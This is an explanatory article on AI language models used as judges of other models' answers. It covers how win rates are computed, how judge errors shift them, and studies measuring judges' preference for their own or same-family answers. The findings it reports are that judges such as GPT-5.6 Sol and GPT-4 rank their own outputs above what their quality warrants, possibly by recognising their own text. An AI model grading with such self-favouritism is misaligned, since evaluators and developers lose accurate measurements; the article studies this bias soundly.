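# Why AI judges' win rates can differ from human preference, and how blind human comparisons test for judge bias

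## How an AI judge produces a win rate, and how it can depart from people's choices

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers and researchers use AI judges because many chatbot requests have no answer key. A program can check a multiple-choice answer but cannot easily check whether a travel post about Hawaii is engaging, and paying people to read thousands of such posts is slow and expensive. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a prompt and two answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. A system's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

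Using AI models as judges became standard after 2023. That year, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of people. It used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and Chatbot Arena, a public website where a user puts one question to two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better reply. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and the paper suggested that the method "could become a new standard". *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) dates the method's wide adoption to that paper and one other from the same year. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) lists model alignment, leaderboards and quality control among its uses. Developers also use AI judges to compare variants of a model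 or filter candidate answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) puts the cost at orders of magnitude below that of human annotators.

### One comparison, from prompt to win rate

An example from Zheng and colleagues starts with an exam question about what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds. The user then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as an assistant, gives three nearly identical lines about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, a chatbot built on it, writes a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

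A script pastes the conversation and both answers, labeled Assistant A and Assistant B, into a prompt for the judge. The MT-Bench prompt tells the judge to act impartially and choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better. It lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors, without ranking them. It also tells the judge to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, write a short explanation, and finish with a code for A, B or a tie. Newer prompts can be much shorter. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, asked only which response better serves the user's request, with at most three sentences of justification before the verdict.

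GPT-4 picked Vicuna's answer, and few readers would disagree with that choice. But its explanation praised the answer as accurate, even though one of the answer's three examples was wrong. Vicuna had written that the central bank's bond purchases may push mortgage and car-loan rates up, when they normally push them down. The mistake in GPT-4's explanation doesn't affect the win rate, which uses only the final letter of its verdict.

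Because a judge may lean towards whichever answer comes first, careful evaluators run each comparison twice and swap the answers in between. Zheng and colleagues award a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record a tie. Han and Kim do the same. Averaging comes last. Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, write the calculation out:

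win rate = (wins + ties ÷ 2) ÷ (wins + losses + ties)

If each tie counts as half a win, a system with 52 wins, 18 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 61%. Evaluators who treat ties differently will report a different figure.

Jin and colleagues also had people and GPT-4 judge the same match-ups between three ways of training a model to improve its answers. They used 486 prompts and took the majority choice of five paid raters as the human verdict. The leading method's win rate was 58.5% with human raters and 68.8% with GPT-4 in one match-up, 64.0% and 70.0% in another, and 54.0% and 56.9% in the third. People and GPT-4 favored the same method each time, but in the first match-up GPT-4 put the leader 18.8 points above 50%, more than double the 8.5 points from people.

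### Why a judge and people can differ

Some of the difference is random error, meaning mistakes that a judge makes at the same rate whichever system people prefer. Part of this error shows up when a judge changes its verdict between runs. Han and Kim had five recent judges re-judge 4,000 Arena pairs on which users had voted, with each judge judging 500 of them three times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every repeated pair, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did so on 81%. Consistency is only a partial test, since a judge can misread a pair in the same way on every run. Polling the same model repeatedly doesn't help much either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), errors within juries made up of a single Qwen3 model correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 on one test set, so the extra jurors added very little.

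Directional error favours one side of the comparison more often than the other. If a judge scores every answer half a point too high, the comparison between two systems doesn't change because the extra cancels out, but an extra half point for only one system's answers shifts the result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates both situations. Under several kinds of bias, the uncorrected scores indicated differences that did not exist far more often than the 5% that the tests nominally allow. Real judges also favour one side. Against systems from other companies, Luna gave Anthropic's systems a win rate 24.5 percentage points higher than Arena voters did. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine systems, while two of the Anthropic judges ranked it fourth.

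A judge may also depart from people's choices without making a mistake, because it applies different criteria. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separated noticing a difference between two answers from deciding how much it matters. They had 21 judges name an overall winner and, in separate queries, compare the answers on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Among the 19 judges without severe position bias, two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. These 19 judges split 8 to 11 over one pair of home-workout answers, yet all 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 with a stable verdict on insight found the other more insightful. Seven human raters behaved similarly on 21 disputed cases, agreeing on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. Different criteria don't explain every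 disagreement, because judges who chose different winners agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and opposite verdicts on accuracy cannot both be right.

In an interview-research study, *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), human raters looked for interpretive depth, while the judge gave higher scores for literal correspondence and compliance with the task. The judge gave one interpretation full marks for correctness, but people marked it down because the interviewee had only been acknowledging a change of topic. In Han and Kim's data, the two larger Anthropic judges agreed with voters less than the cheap judges from Anthropic and Google did. Han and Kim suggest a related explanation, that larger models may give correctness more weight than presentation, but they did not test it.

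Verdicts alone cannot show which of these explanations is right. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* points out that comparison data cannot separate an answer's quality from the judge's preferences about presentation without some further assumption. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) add that a gap between the judge's choices and people's may reflect a fault in the judge, a harmless difference, or a bias among people. They argue that if the aim is to predict human choices, corrections should be relative to human preference, since removing a preference that the judge shares with people would widen the gap.

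### What errors do to the win rate

Suppose there are no ties and people's verdict on each pair is the reference, so an "error" is any judge verdict that differs from theirs, whatever the cause. People prefer system X to system Y in a share *h* of the pairs. The judge picks Y in a share *e*₁ of those pairs, and it picks X in a share *e*₂ of the pairs where people prefer Y.

X's wins under the judge come from two places: the pairs where people chose X and the judge did too, which make up *h*(1 − *e*₁) of the total, and the pairs where people chose Y and the judge flipped the verdict, which make up (1 − *h*)*e*₂. The judge's win rate for X is therefore

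*h*(1 − *e*₁) + (1 − *h*)*e*₂

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for the share of answers that a judge marks correct. Fiedler notes that the formula also applies to win rates, so a raw win rate estimates how often the judge prefers X, which may be more or less often than people do.

In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, people prefer X in 50 and Y in 50. If a judge flips 20% of the verdicts for X and 20% of those for Y, X loses ten wins and gains ten, so its win rate stays at 50%. If a judge instead flips 10% of the verdicts for X and 30% of those for Y, X loses five wins and gains fifteen, so its win rate rises to 60%. Both judges agree with people on 80 of the 100 pairs. Agreement depends on the total number of flips, but the shift in the win rate depends on how many more flips go one way than the other.

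| People's win rate for X | Flips against X | Flips towards X | Judge's win rate for X | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% of 50 pairs = 10 | 20% of 50 pairs = 10 | 50% | 80% |
| 50% | 10% of 50 pairs = 5 | 30% of 50 pairs = 15 | 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 20% of 70 pairs = 14 | 20% of 30 pairs = 6 | 62% | 80% |

The last row shows that random error also moves win rates. If people prefer X on 70 of 100 pairs and the judge flips 20% of the results each way, X loses 14 wins and gains only 6, because the leading system has more wins to lose. Its win rate falls to 62%. Equal flip rates of *e* multiply the distance from 50% by 1 − 2*e*, so the distance here shrinks from 20 points to 12. As long as *e* is below one half, the same system stays ahead, unless chance changes the order in a small sample.

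Unequal flip rates offer no such protection. The judge that flips 10% of the pairs where people preferred X and 30% of the pairs where they didn't would report a 50% win rate for X when people preferred it on only a third of the pairs. Lee and colleagues use these same two error rates as their running example, in which the judge overstates the win rate when the human figure is below 75% and understates it when the figure is above 75%. If people preferred X 90% of the time, the judge would report 84%.

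In Jin and colleagues' figures, GPT-4's win rates were further from 50% than people's were. Under the formula, equal flip rates can only move a judge's win rates closer to 50%. Directional error by the judge would explain the gap, but so would random error by the human raters. Suppose people have a settled preference for X on 70% of pairs, but raters pick the wrong answer 30% of the time, whichever answer is preferred. The raters would report a 58% win rate for X. A judge that matched the settled preference perfectly would report 70% and look biased towards X. Random error may also affect Han and Kim's data, where each pair has only one user's vote. Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, the judges whose rankings came closest to the voters', tended to rate the companies whose systems voters ranked high even higher, and those ranked low even lower. A judge that shared the voters' preferences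 but made fewer random errors would do the same.

Collecting more verdicts makes the estimate of a judge's win rate more precise, but doesn't correct a judge whose win rate is on the opposite side of 50% from the voters'. For 23 pairs of systems where the voters' win rate was at least ten points away from 50%, Han and Kim resampled the verdicts to see how many each judge needed to reliably name the voters' winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite did so with 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs. Luna failed on 16 pairs at every sample size up to 100 verdicts, though it ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have hurt its performance. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on eight.

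An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the judge's win rate by subtracting *e*₂ and dividing by 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂. For the judge that reported 60%, this gives 0.30 divided by 0.60, or 50%, which matches people's choices. But the evaluator must estimate the error rates from human verdicts on a sample of pairs, and a small sample makes those estimates noisy. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on six older chatbots with Arena votes, using 100 random splits of the data. With Google's Gemini-3-Flash as judge, the raw verdicts never reproduced the full human ranking, while the corrected ones did so in 37 splits. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the raw ranking was already right in 86 splits, and the correction reduced that to 46. With a larger human sample, the corrected ranking was right in 75 splits, compared with 61 for the raw ranking at the same split sizes. Fiedler warns against saving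 labour by measuring a judge's error rates on one system's answers and applying them to another's. In a test on biology questions, doing so produced a confident result in favour of the less accurate model.

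## Measuring whether a judge favours its own model family

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right, because they may be better. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs that each include one of its own answers, and it picks its own answer 90 times. The verdicts alone don't show whether that win rate is correct. It is correct if people would also have picked the model's answer 90 times, but if they would have picked it only 75 times, the judge has given itself 15 extra wins.

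Self-preference is the extent to which a judge favours its own answers beyond what their quality warrants. Same-family preference is the same effect for answers from other models in the judge's family, such as when one Qwen model judges another. To measure either, researchers need an estimate of quality that doesn't come from the judge. They have tried several, and the choice can change both the size and sign of the result.

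### Estimating what the answers deserve

One option is to ask other models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 vote on each pair and treated the majority verdict as the true, or "gold", one. Their DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold verdicts give them. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, *b* the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ the S-shaped function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. An unbiased judge picks the answer with probability σ(δ) and the biased one with probability σ(δ + *b*), so

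DBG = average of σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ)

One of their match-ups shows why a judge's win rates should be compared with the gold verdicts, not just with another judge's. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while the gold verdicts gave them 54.5%, so Qwen, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers. A comparison with the Llama judge alone, which gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, would suggest that Qwen slightly favoured itself.

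The method assumes that the gold judges' own biases are small or cancel out. Human raters agreed with the gold verdict on 74 of 100 pairs, and the overall win rates were close (63% from people, 66% from the gold judges). A more serious weakness is that the score treats any departure from the gold verdicts as favouritism. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, against 2.1 for the version with 14 billion. But a judge that picked winners at random would give its own answers a 50% win rate. If the gold judges gave those answers 8%, it would score 42 points without favouring them.

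Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings instead. Trained raters scored 5,364 answers from nine models on criteria such as completeness and faithfulness, three raters to an answer, and the same nine models scored the answers too. A regression then predicts each judge's score:

judge's score = judge's usual leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if a relative wrote it) + error

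The full equation also has an overall constant and an adjustment for each criterion. The slope β accounts for a judge being more or less sensitive to quality than people are, and γ and λ are the self-preference and same-family preference that remain after accounting for quality. In one illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.4 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

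GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings predicted. Two older Claude models showed almost no effect, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 when average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but they were about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

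This approach assumes that people and the judge share every other bias. If a judge favours long answers more than people do, and also writes long answers, the regression may count its preference for length as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues added a control for length and the estimates changed little, but they could not control for every feature of style. Noise in the human ratings is also a problem, because any part of the quality difference that the raters miss can be included in γ.

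Some tasks need no raters. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, all of which a program can mark. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven rivals. Keeping only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, the researchers calculated two shares:

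- **Legitimate self-preference:** of the pairs where the judge picked its own answer, the share where that answer was correct.
- **Harmful self-preference:** of the pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, the share where it picked that answer anyway.

On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B scored high on both measures, at 97% and 86%. Both can be high because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a model is right in 96 of 100 pairs, and picks its own answer in 95 of those and in three of the other four. Then 95 of its 98 votes for itself are correct, but it has also chosen its own answer in three of the four pairs it got wrong. The harmful share is the flip rate *e*₂ from the win-rate formula above, with the judge's own answers as system X. The method works only where an answer key exists, and a judge that got a question wrong may be a poor judge of anyone's answer to it.

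Yang and colleagues instead used pairs of equally good answers, where a fair judge would have no reason to prefer either one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against their equals, in both orders. Self-preference is the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs of other models' answers, with one answer in each pair arbitrarily treated as the judge's own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 0.307.

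Two AI judges' scores determined which answers counted as equal in quality, but their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for a tie. Three human experts who sorted difficult cases into groups of similar quality agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels on 79.8% of pairs. Yang and colleagues expect the baseline to subtract a judge's general taste in style, but it counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so a preference for long answers, for example, raises one model's result and lowers the other's by the same amount. The baseline does remove the effect of inconsistency, since a judge that often changes its verdict when the answers are reordered will rarely pick the same answer in both orders.

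### Holding the answers fixed and changing the judge

Another approach needs no separate quality score. Four judges from different model families assess the same answers. Researchers use the average verdict to measure the answers' quality, then check whether each judge favours its own family's answers more than the other judges do. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this method with four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge saw answers it had written, so the study measures only same-family preference.

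Four families make six possible pairs. Each judge compared every pair on 194 prompts, in both orders, which gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgements. An answer received 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. P(j,c) is the average support that judge family *j* gave to candidate family *c*, and the sixteen values form a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate. Awuni and colleagues describe each value as a sum of four parts:

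P(j,c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall average, 0.5. The term a_j is the judge's general tendency to rate candidates highly, which drops out because the judge must pick one winner in each comparison and so can't favour every candidate. The term b_c is the strength of the candidate family, and γ_jc is how far this judge's win rate for this candidate exceeds what the other terms predict. When the judge and candidate belong to the same family, γ_jc is the same-family preference.

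The obvious way to look for bias is to read along a row. Does the Qwen judge give Qwen more support than it gives the other three? The candidate strengths add up to zero across the four families, so if Qwen's strength is *b*, the other three average −*b*/3. The γ terms in a row add up to zero as well. Subtracting the average of the other three from the judge's support for its own family *f* therefore leaves

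row comparison = 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff)

The strength of the family is still in there. A strong family looks biased even if its judge is fair, and a weak family can hide a real preference. Reading down a column instead compares the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with the support Qwen gets from the Llama, Gemma and Yi judges. All four verdicts concern the same answers, so b_f appears on both sides and cancels:

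column comparison = 4/3 × γ_ff

| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Column comparison | Row comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | about 0.06 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | about 0.06 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

Qwen and Yi both score 0.076 down the columns, although Qwen looks heavily biased along the rows, at 0.160, and Yi looks fair, at −0.004. The Yi judge gave its own family slightly less than half the available support, but the other judges gave it even less. The row figures correlated at 0.95 with a standard estimate of each family's strength, so they mostly measured which family wrote better answers. For the column figures, the correlation was −0.24.

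Overall, a family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Part of this gap arises because each of the other judges favours its own family, which lowers its support for the rest. Compared with the average of all four judges, the gap is three quarters as large, or about 5 points.

A column comparison shows that a judge disagrees with the other three, but not whether that judge is wrong. Awuni and colleagues therefore added blind human verdicts to a regression on 248 of the pairs. If Qwen's judge were just better at spotting what is good about Qwen's answers, adding the verdicts should have lowered the same-family coefficient. Instead, it rose slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382. This doesn't rule out the quality explanation, because human verdicts are noisy and might not have reflected small differences in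 quality.

The size of the lift is less certain than its direction. It ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 versions of the analysis, which varied the tie rules, prompt sources and judge sizes. Without the Qwen judge, it fell to 3.7 points. The models are also old now, and the study included none of the commercial models that most evaluators use as judges.

### The hard-question objection

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of the self-preference measured in earlier studies is unrelated to who wrote the answer. Those studies look for bias in cases where the judge's own answer lost, which are mostly questions the judge finds hard. A judge that struggles to answer a question will also struggle to choose between two answers to it, and will sometimes pick its own wrong one by guessing.

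Their test replaces the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question and keeps the same opponent. If a judge votes for its own losing answer 40% of the time and for the other model's 38% of the time, only the 2-point difference can be self-preference. The researchers re-ran four earlier studies this way, including those of Chen, Wei and colleagues and Chen, Wang and colleagues, on 37,448 evaluation pairs. Only 51% of the original findings stayed statistically significant. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the judge assessed another model's losing answer.

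The Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, show what happened:

| Judge's size (parameters) | Average probability of voting for its own losing answer | Surplus over another model's losing answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 |

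The smallest judge's choices were close to random, whichever model had written the losing answer. That probably explains most of its very large DBG score. The larger judges voted for their own losing answers much less often than the smallest judge did, but more often than they voted for other models' losing answers. The correction therefore reverses the judges' ranking by apparent bias.

Losing significance is weaker evidence when groups are tiny, as some were here. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B had a surplus of 9.4 points, which just missed the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.051) with only 29 losing answers. The substitute answers may also be worse, or more obviously wrong, than the ones they replace. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that made the same mistake as the judge, and separately only models of similar ability. The results were consistent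 with the main ones, though less precise. For tasks without an answer key, they relied on AI models to decide which answer had lost.

A modified form of the objection applies to the panel study. Random errors pull a judge's support towards 0.5, as they do a win rate. The other three judges gave Yi 0.421, so a Yi judge that guessed on every pair would give its family 0.5 and produce a lift of about 8 points without any favouritism. The actual Yi judge gave 0.497, so Yi's lift might be entirely due to random error. Random error explains the other three families' lifts less well, because their own judges gave them more than 0.5. The Qwen judge's support for Qwen was also further from 0.5 than the other judges' support was, whereas guessing would have brought it closer.

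### Yes-or-no criteria and medical answers

Two studies of more recent judges allow a stricter test. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied judges that use a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria, rather than choosing between two answers. In one experiment, each criterion was whether a piece of code would pass a particular test, which a computer can check by running the code. The measure is the share of failed criteria that a judge wrongly marks as passed in its own answers, divided by the same share for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

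On the programming tasks, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, but it also got 97% of its verdicts right, and a ratio can be very large when both error rates behind it are small. Its few failures might also have been unusually hard to spot. So Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often all twelve judges had marked them correctly, and recalculated the ratio within each group. In the two hardest groups, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14. Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from 1.8 overall to 1.9 and 1.3. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 6.0 to 1.1 and 2.0, neither clearly different from 1. Difficulty therefore explains much of the apparent self-preference in gpt-oss-120b, but little of it in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

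With a simpler set of checkable instructions, such as "no commas", most of the ratios were only slightly above 1. On those instructions, pairwise comparison produced considerably more self-preference than rubrics, perhaps because the judge compares its own answer directly with another model's. The researchers tested this only on open models. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

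They also tested judges on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with human-written criteria, some of which are matters of opinion, such as tone. GPT-5 favoured its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, after adjusting for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B favoured its own by almost 11. The two Llama 4 judges were less likely to overlook failures in their own answers than in other models'. HealthBench has no answer key, so the reference was again a vote among AI judges.

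Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, studied medical answers with newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked, and then each ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, holds the answer fixed and changes the judge, as the column comparison does:

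Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the answer's own judge

First place is rank 1, so a positive number means the judge placed its own answer higher than the other judges did. The average was +1.22 positions, and all eight judges scored above zero, from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Simpler measures would have picked out different judges. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competition, but the outside judges also thought its answers were the best. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of the competition, but the outside judges ranked it 0.73 positions lower still. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Raw scores depend on both a judge's opinion of an answer and how strictly it marks in general, while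 ranks remove the effect of general strictness.

Ranks also limit how much bias can be measured. The outside judges already placed Opus's answers second on average, so Opus could move them up by only about one position. Its bias of +0.97 is nearly the maximum possible, so it isn't evidence that Opus is fairer than Sol.

Random ranking doesn't explain the largest effects. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. The outside judges placed Sol's answers at about 4.7, so random ranking would have given Sol a bias close to zero. Sol placed its own answers at about 1.7. For the two Qwen models, whose answers the other judges ranked near the bottom, random errors would raise the measured bias and may account for some or all of its small positive value.

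Ansari and colleagues also tested whether the bias depends on telling the judge which model wrote each answer. When they labelled every answer to 200 questions with the name of its model, the bias fell by 0.094 positions, from 1.24 to 1.15. Hiding the names therefore doesn't prevent the bias, and the judges must be responding to something in the text. Removing the five scoring criteria also made little difference. The bias was 1.26 on 100 questions where the judges ranked the answers on overall quality alone.

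On average, the two judges in each family ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show how much judges favour the other model in their family. The study also has no human rankings for comparison, because the physicians' review was still incomplete. Sol's rankings of its own answers differ sharply from those of seven other models, which are more likely to be right but are also language models.

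### Whether stronger models are fairer judges

In a study of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its ability to recognise a clearly better one predicted which group it fell into. Of the 13 models that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavoured themselves by more than that, and three were in between. Two versions of the same model, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 0.024 and 0.226. These results give little support to the hope that the most capable judge will be the most impartial, which is one reason evaluators often choose the most capable model available.

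Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the opposite end of the scale from LongCat, at −0.229. This seems to conflict with the rubric study, where the same model was 1.8 times as likely to overlook failures in its own code as in unrelated models' code, although its ratios for simple instructions and medical conversations were close to 1. The two studies used different tasks and references. Yang and colleagues let GPT-5 and Gemini decide which answers were equal to Claude's. If those two overrate Claude's answers, then Claude's answer is actually worse in many of the "equal" pairs, and a fair judge would vote against it. Judges from other companies can overrate Claude, as Luna did in the Arena comparison described earlier, but nobody has checked whether that happened here.

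Studies disagree about whether stronger models are more biased judges, partly because they measure different things. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models had DBG scores closer to zero and recommended them as judges, but their measure also counts a weak judge's random errors. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models judged more accurately and were usually right when they voted for themselves. On maths and multiple-choice questions, however, stronger models were also more likely to vote for their own answer when it was wrong. After the correction for hard questions, the remaining surplus is mostly in the larger judges.

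The effect on a win rate also depends on how many losing answers the judge has. In the multiple-choice results of Roytburg and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B had 210 losing answers and voted for them with an average probability of 18.7%, which gives about 39 undeserved wins. Llama-3.3-70B had only 58 losing answers but voted for them with an average probability of 65.4%, which gives about 38. In the Qwen2.5 family, however, the 72-billion-parameter model had about 31 undeserved wins, while the 3-billion one had about 93.

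## Why judges favour text like their own

Better answers and hard questions explain much of judges' preference for their own models, but not all of it. Researchers have proposed four causes for the rest. A judge may favour text that it finds easy to predict, or it may recognise its own writing. Developers may have used the judge's output to train the model it is judging. The prompt may also identify which model wrote the answer. Most experiments so far have changed more than one of these factors at once.

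### Familiar text

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it can assign probabilities to someone else's text in the same way. Suppose a judge reads a two-token phrase and gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. Their natural logarithms are −0.69 and −2.08, so the phrase has an average log-probability of about −1.39. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale:

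perplexity = e^(−average log-probability)

The perplexity here is 4, so the phrase was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among four equally likely tokens. If both tokens had a probability of 0.5, the average log probability would be −0.69 and the perplexity would be 2.

Models tend to write what they find probable, so a model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it. A judge that rewards low perplexity will therefore favour its own answers even if it can't tell who wrote them. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested this idea on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer.

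Four of the six open models tested favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, those four picked their own answers about as often as they picked other models' answers. Llama 2 and Llama 3 judges also responded to perplexity more than people did, although the data included none of their own answers.

GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the judges but was missing from this test. It agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 opened its list with a disclaimer that it couldn't see the objects around the user. People preferred a rival's list without a disclaimer, but GPT-4 chose its own. Such a habitual disclaimer was probably easy for GPT-4 to predict, but the researchers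 couldn't check because OpenAI's models did not provide the necessary probabilities. The OpenAssistant model also complicates the explanation, because it rewarded low perplexity more than people did and yet slightly underrated its own answers.

In the four-family panel, Awuni and colleagues extended the test to answers from other models in the judge's family. Answers from the judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69, against −1.38 for other families, equivalent to perplexities of about 2 and 4. In a regression that controlled for length, style and model strength, sharing a family was associated with about 35% higher odds that a judge would support an answer (coefficient 0.299). When the researchers added the difference in log-probability between the two answers, the coefficient fell by 61%, to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds. Predictability mattered almost as much for answers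 from other families as for those from the judge's own, as expected if familiarity explains the preference.

But this doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of same-family preference. The regression is logistic, and adding a predictor to a logistic regression can change the other coefficients even if it is unrelated to the other predictors.

A common cause could also produce the drop. Suppose a company trains all its models to begin with a one-sentence summary and to rate such openings highly. The openings would be predictable to its judge, but the judge would favour them because of the training, not their predictability. Quality could have a similar effect if correct answers are more predictable to a capable judge. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models were usually right when they chose their own answers, so log-probability may partly reflect quality that the other controls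 missed.

The measure is also narrow, because Awuni and colleagues calculated log-probability from only the first 400 characters of each answer, which leaves out most of a long answer. They haven't checked whether the 61% figure holds for longer extracts. To control for style, they used a general score for similarity in meaning and style, which did not predict support. If familiarity affects verdicts, it may do so through smaller details, such as wording or the use of lists.

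In their rubric study, Pombal and colleagues divided all the answers into four groups by perplexity for each of nine open judges, then recalculated self-preference within each group. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, their ratio of overlooked failures should be close to 1 within each group, meaning no self-preference.

In the lowest-perplexity group, the ratio was 1.48 for code (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 for medical conversations, and 0.94 for simple instructions, which is not clearly different from 1. So on code, self-preference persisted among the most predictable answers. But this group contains a quarter of all answers, and a judge's own answers may be the most predictable ones within it, so familiarity could still explain part of the 1.48. The other three groups contained too few of the judges' own answers for a reliable comparison.

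### Self-recognition

A judge might instead favour its own answers because it recognises them. This could happen without the model having any concept of itself, as long as it can distinguish its own text from other text and this affects its verdicts.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested the idea on summaries of news articles. Without any special training, GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those written by people and two other models. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training the finished models further on pairs of summaries of 500 articles until each learned to identify the summary it had written.

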